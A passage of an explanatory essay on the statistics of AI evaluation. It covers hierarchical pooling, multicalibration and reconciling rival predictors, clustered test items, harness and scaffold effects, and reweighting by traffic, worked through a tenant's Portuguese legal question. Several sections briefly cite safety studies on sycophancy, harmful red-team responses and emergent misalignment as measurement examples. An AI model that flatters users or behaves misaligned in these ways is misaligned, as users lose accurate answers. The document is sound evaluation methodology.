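The weight of the prior depends on how much interactions are assumed to vary. In the earlier model, the prior carries as much weight as about 60 answers when σ = 0.5, but about 11 when σ = 1. With σ = 1, the ten prompts raise the tenant's credence from 8.3% to about 13%. With σ = 0.5, they raise it from 6.4% to about 8.2%. A tester who has estimated σ from other pairs can therefore calculate the weight instead of inventing one.

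### Narrow classes with few members

Philosophers have discussed this problem as a conflict between narrowness and precision. The narrowest class describes the case best, but its rate may be very uncertain. In *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, Wallmann (2017) argues that both Thorn's solution and the one in Kyburg and Teng's 2001 book lead to unreasonable probabilities.

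Kyburg's strength rule can give the same answer as failures accumulate and then change it abruptly, as the patent prompts show. After one failure in five, the rule gave 9% to 15%, the interval for all legal prompts. With two failures in five, the patent interval is 5% to 85%, which still contains the legal interval, so the answer stays the same. With three, the patent interval runs from just under 15% to 95%. It no longer contains the legal interval, so the two conflict, and the rule uses only the patent interval because patent prompts are the narrower class.

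A Bayesian estimate changes with each failure. If the prior has a mean of 12% and carries the weight of 20 answers, the estimate would be 13.6% after one failure in five answers, 17.6% after two and 21.6% after three. Wallmann's own solution is also Bayesian. He analyses the data from the narrowest class with what he calls a natural distribution, which he develops from Thorn's and Pollock's ideas.

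Testers can measure how much narrow classes usually differ from broad ones. This puts them in a better position than a philosopher seeking a rule for direct inference, who needs a distribution that anyone could adopt from the frequencies alone. Five patent prompts should count for little if failure rates are nearly the same across legal topics, but for a good deal if they vary widely.

### What it is worth to test the overlap

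Ten answers can be enough to change a decision. The law firm discussed earlier spends $10 to check a citation and loses $200 if it misses an invented one, so checking is worthwhile when its credence that a citation is invented is above 5%. At a credence of 6%, it checks every citation. If its prior is worth 20 answers, there is a 60% chance that ten new prompts produce no failures, which would lower its credence to 4% and let it stop checking. Skipping a check would then save $10 and add an expected loss of $8, for an expected gain of $2 on each later citation. If any of the ten answers fails, the firm keeps checking.

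The expected benefit of the test is therefore 60% of $2, or $1.20 per later citation. If each answer contains one citation, checking the ten answers costs $100, so the test pays for itself if the firm expects more than about 83 further citations of this kind. With a prior worth 200 answers, the firm's credence would be 5.7% after ten answers with no failures. It would keep checking citations regardless of the test results, so it would have no reason to run the test. Someone who is sure that effects combine without interactions will always consider testing combinations a waste, but would also lose the most if that belief were wrong.

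Partial pooling also reduces the work of testing many overlaps. Testing all 400 pairs of subjects and languages with ten prompts each would mean checking 4,000 answers, compared with 80,000 at 200 prompts each. With ten prompts, most pairs would have one failure or none, which is little evidence about any single pair. But the 400 pairs together would give a much better estimate of σ than 20 pairs can, and so a better credence for each pair.

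### Evidence from AI evaluations

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated their software on real test results, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both. This helps with the base rate problem from the previous section, where adding 4,000 arithmetic prompts halved the base rate. A hierarchical model counts those prompts as one more subject, however many there are.

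In a second example, four AI models attempted up to 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, usually ten times per task. On most tasks a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so a single success rate per difficulty level described the results badly. Luettgau and colleagues therefore proposed a statistical model in which each task has its own success rate. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, likewise found that repeated runs often vary more than a fixed success rate would produce, especially for agents.

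A later study with the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of results. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helped an agent changed a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. This is evidence that the hierarchical estimates are more stable, which is useful with small samples, but a stable estimate can still be wrong if the prior is too strong.

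Kawano and colleagues tested the accuracy of such estimates more directly, using data for which they had every outcome. They took the language model phi-4's answers to 9,324 questions of 34 types and estimated its accuracy on each type from only a tenth of the results, about 27 per type. Using each type's own sample alone gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking all types towards a common average barely reduced it. Adding other information, such as how many earlier AI models had answered each question correctly, and grouping related types together helped much more. With both, the error fell to 5.9 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

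The value of pooling depends mostly on what testers pool towards. If anyone had tested how often earlier models invented sources on Portuguese legal questions, that rate would likely be a better guide for the tenant than the average over all subjects and languages.

Kawano and colleagues also studied combinations of features, which are closer to the tenant's case. Their second data set had 68,371 responses that users rated from 1 to 100, covering all 63 combinations of 21 language models and three types of conversation. With a tenth of the ratings, separate estimates for each combination had a typical error of 2.5 points. The best pooled estimates used another AI model's guesses at the ratings, along with features such as response length, and had an error of 1.5 points. In the quarter of combinations where the separate estimates were least precise, pooling narrowed the intervals from 15 points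 to 7.

Each of those combinations had ratings, about 108 on average, but the tenant's has none. Kawano and colleagues say their models could also produce estimates for a group without results if the other information about it is available, but they describe this as an extension of their work. Such an estimate would be only a prediction, with no results from the group itself to correct it. Testing even ten Portuguese legal prompts would provide results that could be used to correct the prediction.

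## Reconciling rival predictors over many requests

If testers can run only a few new prompts, a good choice is prompts on which two sets of predictions differ. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that if two ways of predicting an outcome differ a lot on many cases, a modest amount of data will show that at least one is wrong and how to improve it. Their argument addresses what they call the reference class problem at scale, which concerns rules for making many predictions. They don't claim that data can settle the individual reference class problem, which concerns what to believe about a single case.

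### One prediction and many

Roth and Tolbert illustrate the individual problem with Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 of them pay. The crowd includes 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person who is both. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert see no statistical basis for choosing between these rates, because the class that fits Alfred best has no other members.

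These particular figures happen to settle whether Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must belong to both groups. Only Alfred does, so he paid. If the total had been eleven, he might or might not have paid.

*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes an earlier comparison of three established scores for the risk of heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Roth and Tolbert argue that such disagreements are easier to resolve when a hospital or insurer makes thousands of predictions, because the predictions can then be checked against how many patients fall ill, which is impossible with a probability for one patient.

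### Predictors that fit every known rate

A predictor is any rule that gives each request a probability of failure, whether it is a table, a formula or another AI model. Roth and Tolbert call a predictor ε-consistent with a reference class if

|average prediction in the class − share of the class that fails| ≤ ε.

A predictor is multicalibrated for a list of classes if it is consistent with all of them at once, including classes that overlap. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three other computer scientists introduced the idea in 2018 and showed that it is always possible to find such a predictor. The data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so going from 40 subgroups to 400 pairs of subgroups requires about 60% more data. Rare classes also increase the amount required, because testers need enough examples of the rarest one.

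Multicalibration removes the need to choose between 12% and 2%, since one predictor can be right on average for both legal requests and Portuguese ones. But it doesn't determine the prediction for requests that are both. Suppose 60 of every 4,000 real requests are Portuguese legal ones, and the subgroup rates include them. One tester, Clara, builds a predictor that gives all legal requests the same probability, whatever their language. Another, Daniel, builds one that gives all Portuguese requests the same probability, whatever their subject. Each then adjusts their remaining predictions to fit the known rates.

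| Kind of request | Number | Clara's prediction | Daniel's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and Portuguese | 60 | 12% | 2% |
| Legal only | 440 | 12% | 13.4% |
| Portuguese only | 440 | 0.6% | 2% |
| Neither | 3,060 | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Both predictors average 12% on legal requests, 2% on Portuguese ones and 5% overall, so the known rates can't favour either.

### Correcting a predictor where it differs from its rival

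Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give a procedure for such cases, which they call Reconcile. The two testers first agree on a margin ε, beyond which a difference counts as a disagreement, and on a share α of requests, below which they will tolerate disagreement. They then proceed as follows:

1. Collect the requests on which the predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if these make up less than α of all requests.
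2. Separate the requests where Clara's prediction is higher from those where Daniel's is higher.
3. In each of these two groups, measure the failure rate and compare it with each predictor's average.
4. Find the largest error, after squaring each error and multiplying it by the group's share of all requests. Correct that predictor by adding the difference to its predictions throughout the group.
5. Start again with the corrected predictor.

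Separating the groups in step 2 keeps differences in opposite directions from cancelling out. In a group where all of Clara's predictions are more than 5 points higher than the other predictor's, her average is too. At least one predictor's average must therefore be more than 2.5 points from the measured rate.

With a margin of 5 points and a tolerated share of 1%, Clara and Daniel disagree only about Portuguese legal requests. If one of them is right, testing about 65 new prompts should show which. Clara expects about eight failures among them, and Daniel expects about one. If they side with Clara at four or more failures and with Daniel otherwise, they will pick the wrong predictor about 4% of the time, whichever of them is right.

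The true rate may match neither prediction. Suppose they check 200 answers and find 18 failures, a rate of 9%. The 95% interval is about 6% to 14%, which rules out Daniel's 2% but not Clara's 12%. Daniel's error is 7 points and Clara's is 3, so the procedure raises Daniel's prediction for these requests to 9%. The predictions now differ by 3 points, which is within the margin, so the procedure stops. Clara could still lower her prediction to 9%, or both could predict a slightly lower rate if they pooled the result with other subgroups in a hierarchical model.

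The correction also raises Daniel's average for all Portuguese requests from 2% to 2.8%. To get closer to the known 2%, he has to lower his predictions for other Portuguese requests, which he can do by treating Portuguese legal requests as one more class on the list. In effect, he has added an interaction to his predictor. Roth and colleagues point out that equally accurate predictors can keep disagreeing if they must all take a certain form, such as a sum of separate effects. Their procedure avoids this because a corrected predictor may take any form.

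### Why the corrections come to an end

Each correction makes a predictor more accurate. Suppose that its predictions for a group are too low by Δ on average. For a request with prediction f and outcome y, adding Δ changes the squared error from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², a change of 2Δ(f − y) + Δ². Over the group, f − y averages −Δ, so the average change is −2Δ² + Δ², or −Δ². Predictions outside the group stay the same, so the squared error over all requests falls by

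(group's share of all requests) × Δ².

Daniel's correction reduces the average penalty per request by 0.015 × 0.07², or about 0.00007. Over 4,000 requests, that lowers the total penalty by about 0.3, roughly a tenth of what the forecaster in Thorn's comparison gained by treating legal prompts separately. The correction gains little because it affects few requests.

The procedure must stop because squared error can't fall below zero and each correction uses up some of it. If at least a share α of requests is in dispute, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all requests, and one predictor is off by at least ε/2 there. Correcting it lowers its squared error by at least αε²/8. Roth and colleagues round the corrections, which can halve this gain, and so they get

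number of corrections ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²),

where B₁ and B₂ are the predictors' squared errors at the start. For Clara and Daniel, these are about 0.047 each, and the bound is about 60,000 corrections. They needed one.

Roth and Tolbert give an example in which the predictors start with squared errors of at most 0.1 and the goal is to bring them within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases. They estimate that this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. These figures leave out constant factors, and the bound above gives 25,600 rounds for the same case.

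In practice, the procedure seems much faster than the bound suggests. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, were the first to implement it. They tried it on pairs of similarly accurate predictors for five standard datasets, including ones on reoffending and credit, and report that the predictors quickly became almost identical. They also found that if one predictor is accurate for a large enough minority group, reconciling the others with it improves their accuracy for that group, which is an advantage over simply averaging the predictors. By contrast, the average of Clara's and Daniel's original predictions would be 7%, whatever the new tests showed.

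### Rare requests and shared mistakes

The guarantee can easily fail to cover the tenant's request. Roth and Tolbert's example tolerates disagreement on 5% of cases, but Portuguese legal requests are only 1.5% of the total. With a 5% tolerance, Clara and Daniel would have stopped before checking any answers, still 10 points apart on the tenant's request. Roth and colleagues prove that if a class makes up a share μ of all requests, the reconciled predictors' averages for it differ by at most α/μ + ε, where α is the share of requests on which disagreement is tolerated and ε is the margin. Here that bound is more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To be sure of agreeing within 10 points on Portuguese legal requests, with a margin of 5 points, Clara and Daniel would have to tolerate disagreement on no more than 0.075% of all requests.

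In the 2022 paper's estimate, the data needed grow with 1/α³, so halving α, the tolerated share, takes about eight times as much data. The guarantee requires this much because it holds for any two predictors, wherever they differ. But Clara and Daniel can see from their labels where they differ, so they can test those requests directly.

Roth and colleagues also require data that nobody used to build either predictor, drawn from the population the predictors are for. The original suite meets neither requirement. It has no Portuguese legal prompts, so the two predictors never differ by more than about 1.4 points on it, and a tester who ran the procedure on it would conclude that they agree. Clara and Daniel should therefore take their new prompts from real requests if they can, since prompts that testers write may differ from what tenants ask.

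Even with good data, two predictors can agree and both be wrong. For Portuguese legal requests, the formulas that assume no interaction gave 5.0%, 5.8% and 9.7%, depending on the divisor and the scale. Because these estimates are all within 5 points of each other, the procedure would accept any two of them without a test, even if the AI model failed on 15% of such requests. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections stop when the predictors agree, which may be well before they are accurate. It therefore helps to include a rival built on a different assumption, such as a large interaction between law and Portuguese.

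Outsiders can also challenge predictions. Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable" model, which comes with a reserved set of data. Anyone may name a group of cases on which they think the model's predictions are wrong. The owner must correct the model only if the group is large enough and its average prediction is far enough from the measured rate. The same reserved data can be used to test a very large number of challenges. If a developer offered this for predictions about an AI model, a tenants' association could name Portuguese questions about tenancy, provided the reserved data contained enough of them.

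Predictors that agree within a margin can still lead to opposite decisions. For example, predictions of 4% and 6% fall on either side of the law firm's 5% break-even point. Behzad and colleagues mention an extension of the procedure that also makes predictors agree on the best action.

### What remains unknown about a single request

Chang and colleagues go too far in treating the reference class problem as equivalent to the problem of rival predictors, and the procedure as a solution to both. Tolbert says explicitly in a later paper with Roth that the individual problem remains, and an example in the 2022 paper shows why. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps God chose half the days at the beginning of time and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. No record of the weather could distinguish these possibilities.

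A 9% failure rate for Portuguese legal requests is similarly ambiguous. The AI model might fail on each question 9% of the time, or it might always fail on 9% of the questions and never on the others. Submitting the same question repeatedly would show which is closer to the truth, but the procedure uses only group averages.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* makes a related objection to reading group results as facts about individuals.

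The 2024 paper argues that calibration within groups determines what a score means for a group on average, but that we can't read the score as each member's own probability without first solving the reference class problem. For example, Clara's predictor gives every legal request a 12% chance of failure. That is correct on average, since 12% of legal requests do fail, but Portuguese legal requests fail only about 9% of the time.

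Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled predictors still disagree. They can't say what his true probability is. They suggest that, because few people are in his position, an institution can refer such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours him. For the tenant, this could mean having a person check the citations whenever the predictors disagree. This is sensible advice about what to do, but it doesn't settle what credence to hold.

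### Choosing where to be calibrated

Höltgen (2026) thinks the reference class problem "is not actually a problem" in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. On his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces a situation to certain features and turns those features into a number. There is no true probability for the method to discover. Predictions are useful if they are calibrated on the right set of events, meaning they add up to the number of those events that occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so people should choose one that promises calibration on the sets they care about.

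He supports this with a result about decisions. If a person's predictions add up correctly within each set of events that matter equally to that person, the total gain or loss they imply will be the actual total. Take a firm that handles legal requests in all languages. At a rate of 12%, it expects 120 invented citations in a thousand requests. Missing them all would cost $24,000 and checking everything would cost $10,000, so it should check. A Portuguese helpline that handles all subjects expects 20 in a thousand, which would cost $4,000 to miss, so with the same checking cost it should not check. Each uses the correct rate for its own requests, and neither has to decide which rate is the true probability for a request that both might receive.

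Höltgen's answer works well for these two organisations. But a tenants' association that handles only Portuguese legal requests needs the failure rate for those requests, which nobody has measured, and deciding to be calibrated on them doesn't reveal it. If the association adopted Daniel's original 2%, it would skip the checks and expect to lose $4,000 per thousand citations. If the true rate were 9%, it would lose $18,000.

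Höltgen explains why past calibration can be evidence of future calibration. If a predictor's average error over a whole population is 20 points, no more than about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases would have an error below 5 points. Low error on a sample is therefore usually evidence of low error in the population, provided the sample resembles a random draw from it. Höltgen also says that calibration shouldn't be the only standard, because a predictor that gives every request the base rate of 5% is calibrated overall but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

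His account is least helpful to someone who makes only one or a few important decisions. He concedes that calibration on so small a set is "too big of an assumption", although a good record still gives some reason to trust the next prediction, and he suggests more caution in such cases. A tenant with one question can't be calibrated on that question alone unless the prediction is close to 0 or 1. To use a rate, the tenant has to choose a larger set of requests that includes the question, which is the original problem. Thorn's accuracy argument favours using the narrowest set with a known rate, so the 200 new answers would give the tenant a good reason to prefer 9% to 12% or 2%.

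## Dependence among the items of a test suite

So far, we have calculated every interval around a failure rate as if each answer were a separate piece of evidence. That would be reasonable if testers wrote 500 unrelated legal prompts, but they often fill in a few dozen templates instead. One template might ask how much notice a landlord must give in [country]. If the model invents a source for Spain, it will probably invent one for Chile too, so testers learn little more from the second failure.

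Suppose the 500 legal prompts come from 25 templates with 20 versions each, and that three templates produce 33 of the 60 failures, nine produce the other 27, and 13 produce none. Statisticians measure this clustering with ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template, which is about 0.3 here. It would be 0 if the template made no difference and 1 if all versions of a template had the same outcome.

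The effective sample size is the number of unrelated prompts that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 500 legal prompts in clusters of m = 20, the divisor is 6.7, so the prompts give about as much information as 75 independent ones. The 95% interval around 12% widens from about 9–15% to about 5–19%.

The divisor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, comes from the variance of a sum. Each prompt contributes its own variance plus a covariance with each of the other m − 1 prompts from its template, and each covariance is ρ times the variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another. Even at ρ = 0.1, clusters of 25 reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the number of prompts. According to the paper, putting this smaller number into formulas for independent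 answers is only a rough approximation.

More versions of the same templates hardly help, as these figures for ρ = 0.3 show:

| Templates | Versions of each | Prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 75 |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 81 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

However many versions testers write, 25 templates are never worth more than 25/0.3, or about 83 unrelated prompts.

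### How much one version repeats another

A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test with 100 math problem templates and 20 versions of each. One model's accuracy in one language still had a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving it would take about 400 templates. The estimates were as precise as they would have been with about 213 templates and one version of each. If all versions are equally difficult, this implies a ρ of about 0.44, so 20 versions of a problem give about as much information as two unrelated problems.

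An evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026) had 17,942 rows, all made by placing nine sentences in many different frames. An interval calculated from the rows would show how much the score might change with more versions of the same nine sentences, which the paper calls "a quantity nobody wants to know". Users will write other sentences, and nine examples are a poor guide to how the model will handle them.

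Rewording a question also usually adds little precision. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 language models nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model chose the same option in all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions. But accuracy usually fell when the wording changed. On MMLU, the test of 57 subjects that Lin and colleagues also used, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrases and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of the original questions in training. Adding paraphrases may therefore correct this bias even when it adds little precision.

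Repeated answers to the same prompt are also clustered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. In one of its measurements, counting the answers separately would have made the sample look more than a hundred times larger.

It also matters whether a reported rate counts prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. On one of those four, only about half the sampled responses were judged more harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that users receive responses, and that the share of harmful responses can't be calculated from the share of prompts that produced one.

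### How clustering affects the tenant's credence

If each group has 500 unrelated prompts, the gap between the 12% rate for legal prompts and the 2% rate for Portuguese ones is more than six standard errors, and its 95% interval is about 7 to 13 points. If the prompts in each group are related and give only as much information as 75 unrelated ones, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors and the interval is about 2 to 18 points. There is probably still a real difference, but noise could account for much of the observed gap.

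Clustering also affects estimates for the overlap. Without an interaction, the tenant's answer had a 5.8% chance of failing, with a range of 3% to 11% from sampling error. That range widens to about 2% to 14% if only the legal prompts are clustered, and to about 1% to 27% if every group in the suite has the same clustering. These figures are rough because there are so few Portuguese failures.

The items in a new test can also be dependent. The model failed 9% of the 200 Portuguese legal prompts that Clara and Daniel used to compare their predictions, with an interval of 6% to 14%. If those prompts had come from ten templates with ρ = 0.3, they would have provided about as much information as 30 independent prompts, and the interval would have been roughly 3% to 24%. Daniel's prediction of 2% would have been just outside that interval.

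But a high ρ is also useful, because it shows that templates are narrower reference classes with very different failure rates. Suppose an English-language question fits a template on which the model failed 11 times in 20. Partial pooling gives that template's own rate a weight of about 0.9, so the credence that the model will fail the question is about 50%. For a question that fits a template with no failures, the credence is about 1%. The 12% rate is a poor guide to either question, though it is still the best estimate for a legal question that fits none of the templates.

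### When a cluster model is not enough

Testers can add templates to a hierarchical model as another level. This works if they have no reason, before seeing the results, to expect more failures from one template than from another. The model then correctly describes the dependence among the answers.

Exchangeability fails if the labels give her reason to expect different results from different prompts. For example, some legal prompts might require a case citation while others require a one-word answer. Treating these differences as random variation around 12% would widen the interval, but the 12% would still depend on how many prompts of each kind the testers happened to write. She should instead treat the two kinds as separate subgroups and assume exchangeability only within each.

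In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found a similar problem in a safety score that averaged nine tests. Seven tests measured whether models refused harmful requests, and two measured whether their output contained harmful language. The rank correlation between models' ranking on this score and a ranking based on newly generated harmful requests was −0.016, meaning that the two rankings were practically unrelated. The correlation rose to 0.670 when the score included only the seven refusal tests. Adding prompts to each of the nine tests would have made the average more precise without making it a better guide to refusals.

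Lin and colleagues looked for signs that their model of MMLU was wrong. MMLU's questions fall into subjects, and the subjects into four broad domains: science and mathematics, the humanities, the social sciences, and everything else. Lin and colleagues treated the domains as fixed groups because four are too few to show how much domains vary in general.

An infinitely exchangeable series can't have negative covariance, so strongly negative dependence within a subject or domain would count against this model. Each AI model answered each question only once, so Lin and colleagues couldn't measure the covariance between two questions directly. They compared random halves of each subject's questions instead. The lowest correlation, for Qwen3 0.6B on science and mathematics, averaged 0.66 over 500 splits, well above zero.

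This is good evidence that models are consistently better at some subjects than others, but weaker evidence that the subjects are exchangeable. The correlation would also be high if a domain mixed two very different kinds of subject, since models would still score about equally well on each subject in both halves. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that college biology and college mathematics may require different skills although they share a domain.

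For Gemma 2 9B, the wider margin of error under their model is what fewer than 300 independent questions would give, although the test has 14,042. Some of the difference comes from a cautious bound.

### Questions that depend on the correct answer

Questions on one topic can also form groups according to which answer is correct. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 language models' right and wrong answers to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one task, the correct answer was "Yes" for 122 questions and "No" for 128. One model got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, while another did the reverse.

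The first model scored 49%, as if it always answered "Yes". The same behaviour would have scored 80% if testers had written 200 questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and 50 whose correct answer was "No". The 250 answers are worth about two pieces of evidence, one from the "Yes" questions and one from the "No" questions. For someone who knows that a model always gives the same answer, but not which one, success on a "Yes" question guarantees failure on a "No" question. The two results therefore have negative covariance, which infinite exchangeability rules out.

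To find such patterns across the whole collection, Luo and colleagues estimated a map on which each model and each question has a position:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall performance + ease of the question − distance between them.

They then checked whether a question's ten nearest neighbours from the same task had the same correct answer, and compared the level of agreement with that after each of 200 random shuffles of the correct answers within tasks. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than after shuffling and 1 means complete agreement, yes-or-no questions scored 0.96 and questions with lettered options scored 0.37.

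Part of this pattern depends on how testers score the answers. In a second experiment, with 18 models and 2,399 questions from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompts the same and compared two ways of scoring. Answers were grouped more by correct answer when the researchers took the option whose letter the model assigned the highest probability than when they took the option whose text it assigned the highest probability. The difference was 0.09 on the same scale, or 0.06 without one of the models. When the researchers reassigned the letters, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing particular letters.

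These differences can change how models compare. Two models in the main analysis had totals 14 correct answers apart, but on 2,158 questions one model was right and the other was wrong. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answers from the scores, one model fell from 396th to 814th place and the other rose from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better, because in the second experiment a similar adjustment made the rankings agree less with rankings based on scoring the text of the options.

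### The test set-up as a subgroup

The prompts in a suite usually share one set-up, meaning the same format, scoring method and surrounding software. If any part of the set-up affects the model, it can affect all the answers together. In that sense, a suite with a single set-up has only one cluster, however many templates it contains. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that with one source in each group, no analysis of the sample can show how much sources vary. Likewise, no analysis of a suite with one set-up can show how much set-ups vary.

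In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) measured this variation by giving 12 openly available models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks in 26 configurations. The configurations differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method, which either read the model's answer or compared the probabilities of the options. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89%. On average, the share of questions that a model got right every time was 60% across option orders, 40% across prompt formats and 31% across scoring methods.

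On average, 85% of the answers that were right in the standard configuration were wrong in at least one other. But even a model with an independent 98% chance of answering a question correctly in each configuration would have a 41% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 26 attempts. Parupudi also acknowledges that the two configurations based on option probabilities account for much of the effect of scoring. The range of total scores is therefore better evidence that the set-up matters than the share of answers that ever changed. Both results concern multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how much an open answer to a legal question would vary.

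Safety test results can also depend on the set-up. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models 2,617 test cases on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, first directly and then through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, another added a second copy of the model as a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, divided the question among several workers and combined their answers. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

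The first two scaffolds each lowered the overall share of safe answers by 0.8 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The effects varied widely between models. On questions about sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, though the average change across models was only 0.4 points. A tester who relied on that average could have been badly wrong about either model, because scaffold and model interact, as subject and language might for the tenant.

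Map-reduce also changed the questions. When it divided a multiple-choice question, the workers usually received their part without the answer options. Gringras therefore ran a separate experiment in which five models answered 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of answers that didn't defer to the user's opinion rose from 34% in multiple-choice form to 53% in open-ended form, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 85% to 76%. He extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers but used another AI model to judge the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect the scoring as well as the models' behaviour.

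Overall, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5%. Scaffolds still aren't safe to ignore, as the opposite shifts for Opus and Llama show. The study is limited because Gringras built simple versions of the scaffolds and used Opus 4.6 to build much of the evaluation software. Leaving Opus out reduced the effect of map-reduce to 5.6 points.

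The 12% and 2% apply to the set-up in which testers measured them. If the testers sent prompts directly to the model but the tenant uses an app that splits questions into parts, the app is another feature with an unknown effect.

### Checks an evaluator can run

The first check is to resample whole clusters. Testers draw 25 templates at random from their 25, allowing repeats, and calculate the failure rate from all the answers to the templates drawn. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the rates as an interval, which would be roughly 5% to 19% for the legal prompts. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that does this, including for questions that share a passage of text.

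This method makes intervals too narrow when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) mentions about 50 as the usual minimum, so 25 templates are probably too few. Using a t-distribution, which allows for the small number of templates, gives an interval of about 4% to 20%. If all the Portuguese prompts came from a single source text, resampling couldn't give a meaningful interval.

Testers can do this only if they know which prompts belong together. If nobody recorded the templates, testers can group prompts by similarity. Deniz and colleagues represented each prompt as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and removed near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.95. A threshold that high would catch two versions of a sentence but could easily miss two differently worded questions about the same statute.

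Testers can check whether a suspected grouping matters by permuting its labels. In the example, they shuffle the template labels among the 500 legal answers many times and record how much the failure rates vary between the resulting groups. If templates made no difference, the standard deviation of those rates would be about 7 percentage points, but the actual figure is 19. The same check works for other labels, such as who wrote the prompt or which option was correct.

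If testers randomly split the 20 versions of each template into two halves, the templates' failure rates in the two halves should have a correlation of about 0.8 in this example, which shows that the differences between templates are stable. If they instead put 12 templates in one half and 13 in the other, the overall failure rates of the halves would typically differ by about 6 points, compared with about 2 if the template made no difference. This gives a rough sense of how much the 12% depends on which templates the testers happened to write.

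Finally, testers should report each configuration as a separate subgroup with its own failure rate, instead of averaging over configurations. They can use the same prompts in each one, so that differences between prompts don't obscure the effect of the configuration. Using fewer versions of each template limits the extra work. With ρ = 0.3, four versions of each legal template make 100 prompts, which give about as much information as 53 unrelated prompts, while all 500 give about as much as 75. Testing four more configurations with the smaller set would mean checking 400 answers instead of 2,000.

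## Differences between test prompts and real use

Even a careful interval around the 12% rate for legal prompts applies only to other prompts written in the same way. Real users ask about different things in different proportions. They don't choose questions because an earlier model got them wrong, and the model may be able to distinguish their questions from a test. Testers therefore have reason, before seeing any results, to expect different failure rates on test prompts and real requests, so they can't treat the two as exchangeable.

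### Reweighting by traffic

If a developer knows what users ask about, a difference in the mix is easy to correct. The failure rate in a deployment is the sum of the subgroup rates, each multiplied by the subgroup's share of the traffic:

deployment rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here each r is a subgroup's failure rate and each w is its share of requests.

| | Legal (12%) | Portuguese (2%) | Neither (4.3%) | Overall rate |
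|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | 5.0% |
| Law firm | 90% | 0% | 10% | 11.2% |
| General service | 1% | 10% | 89% | 4.2% |

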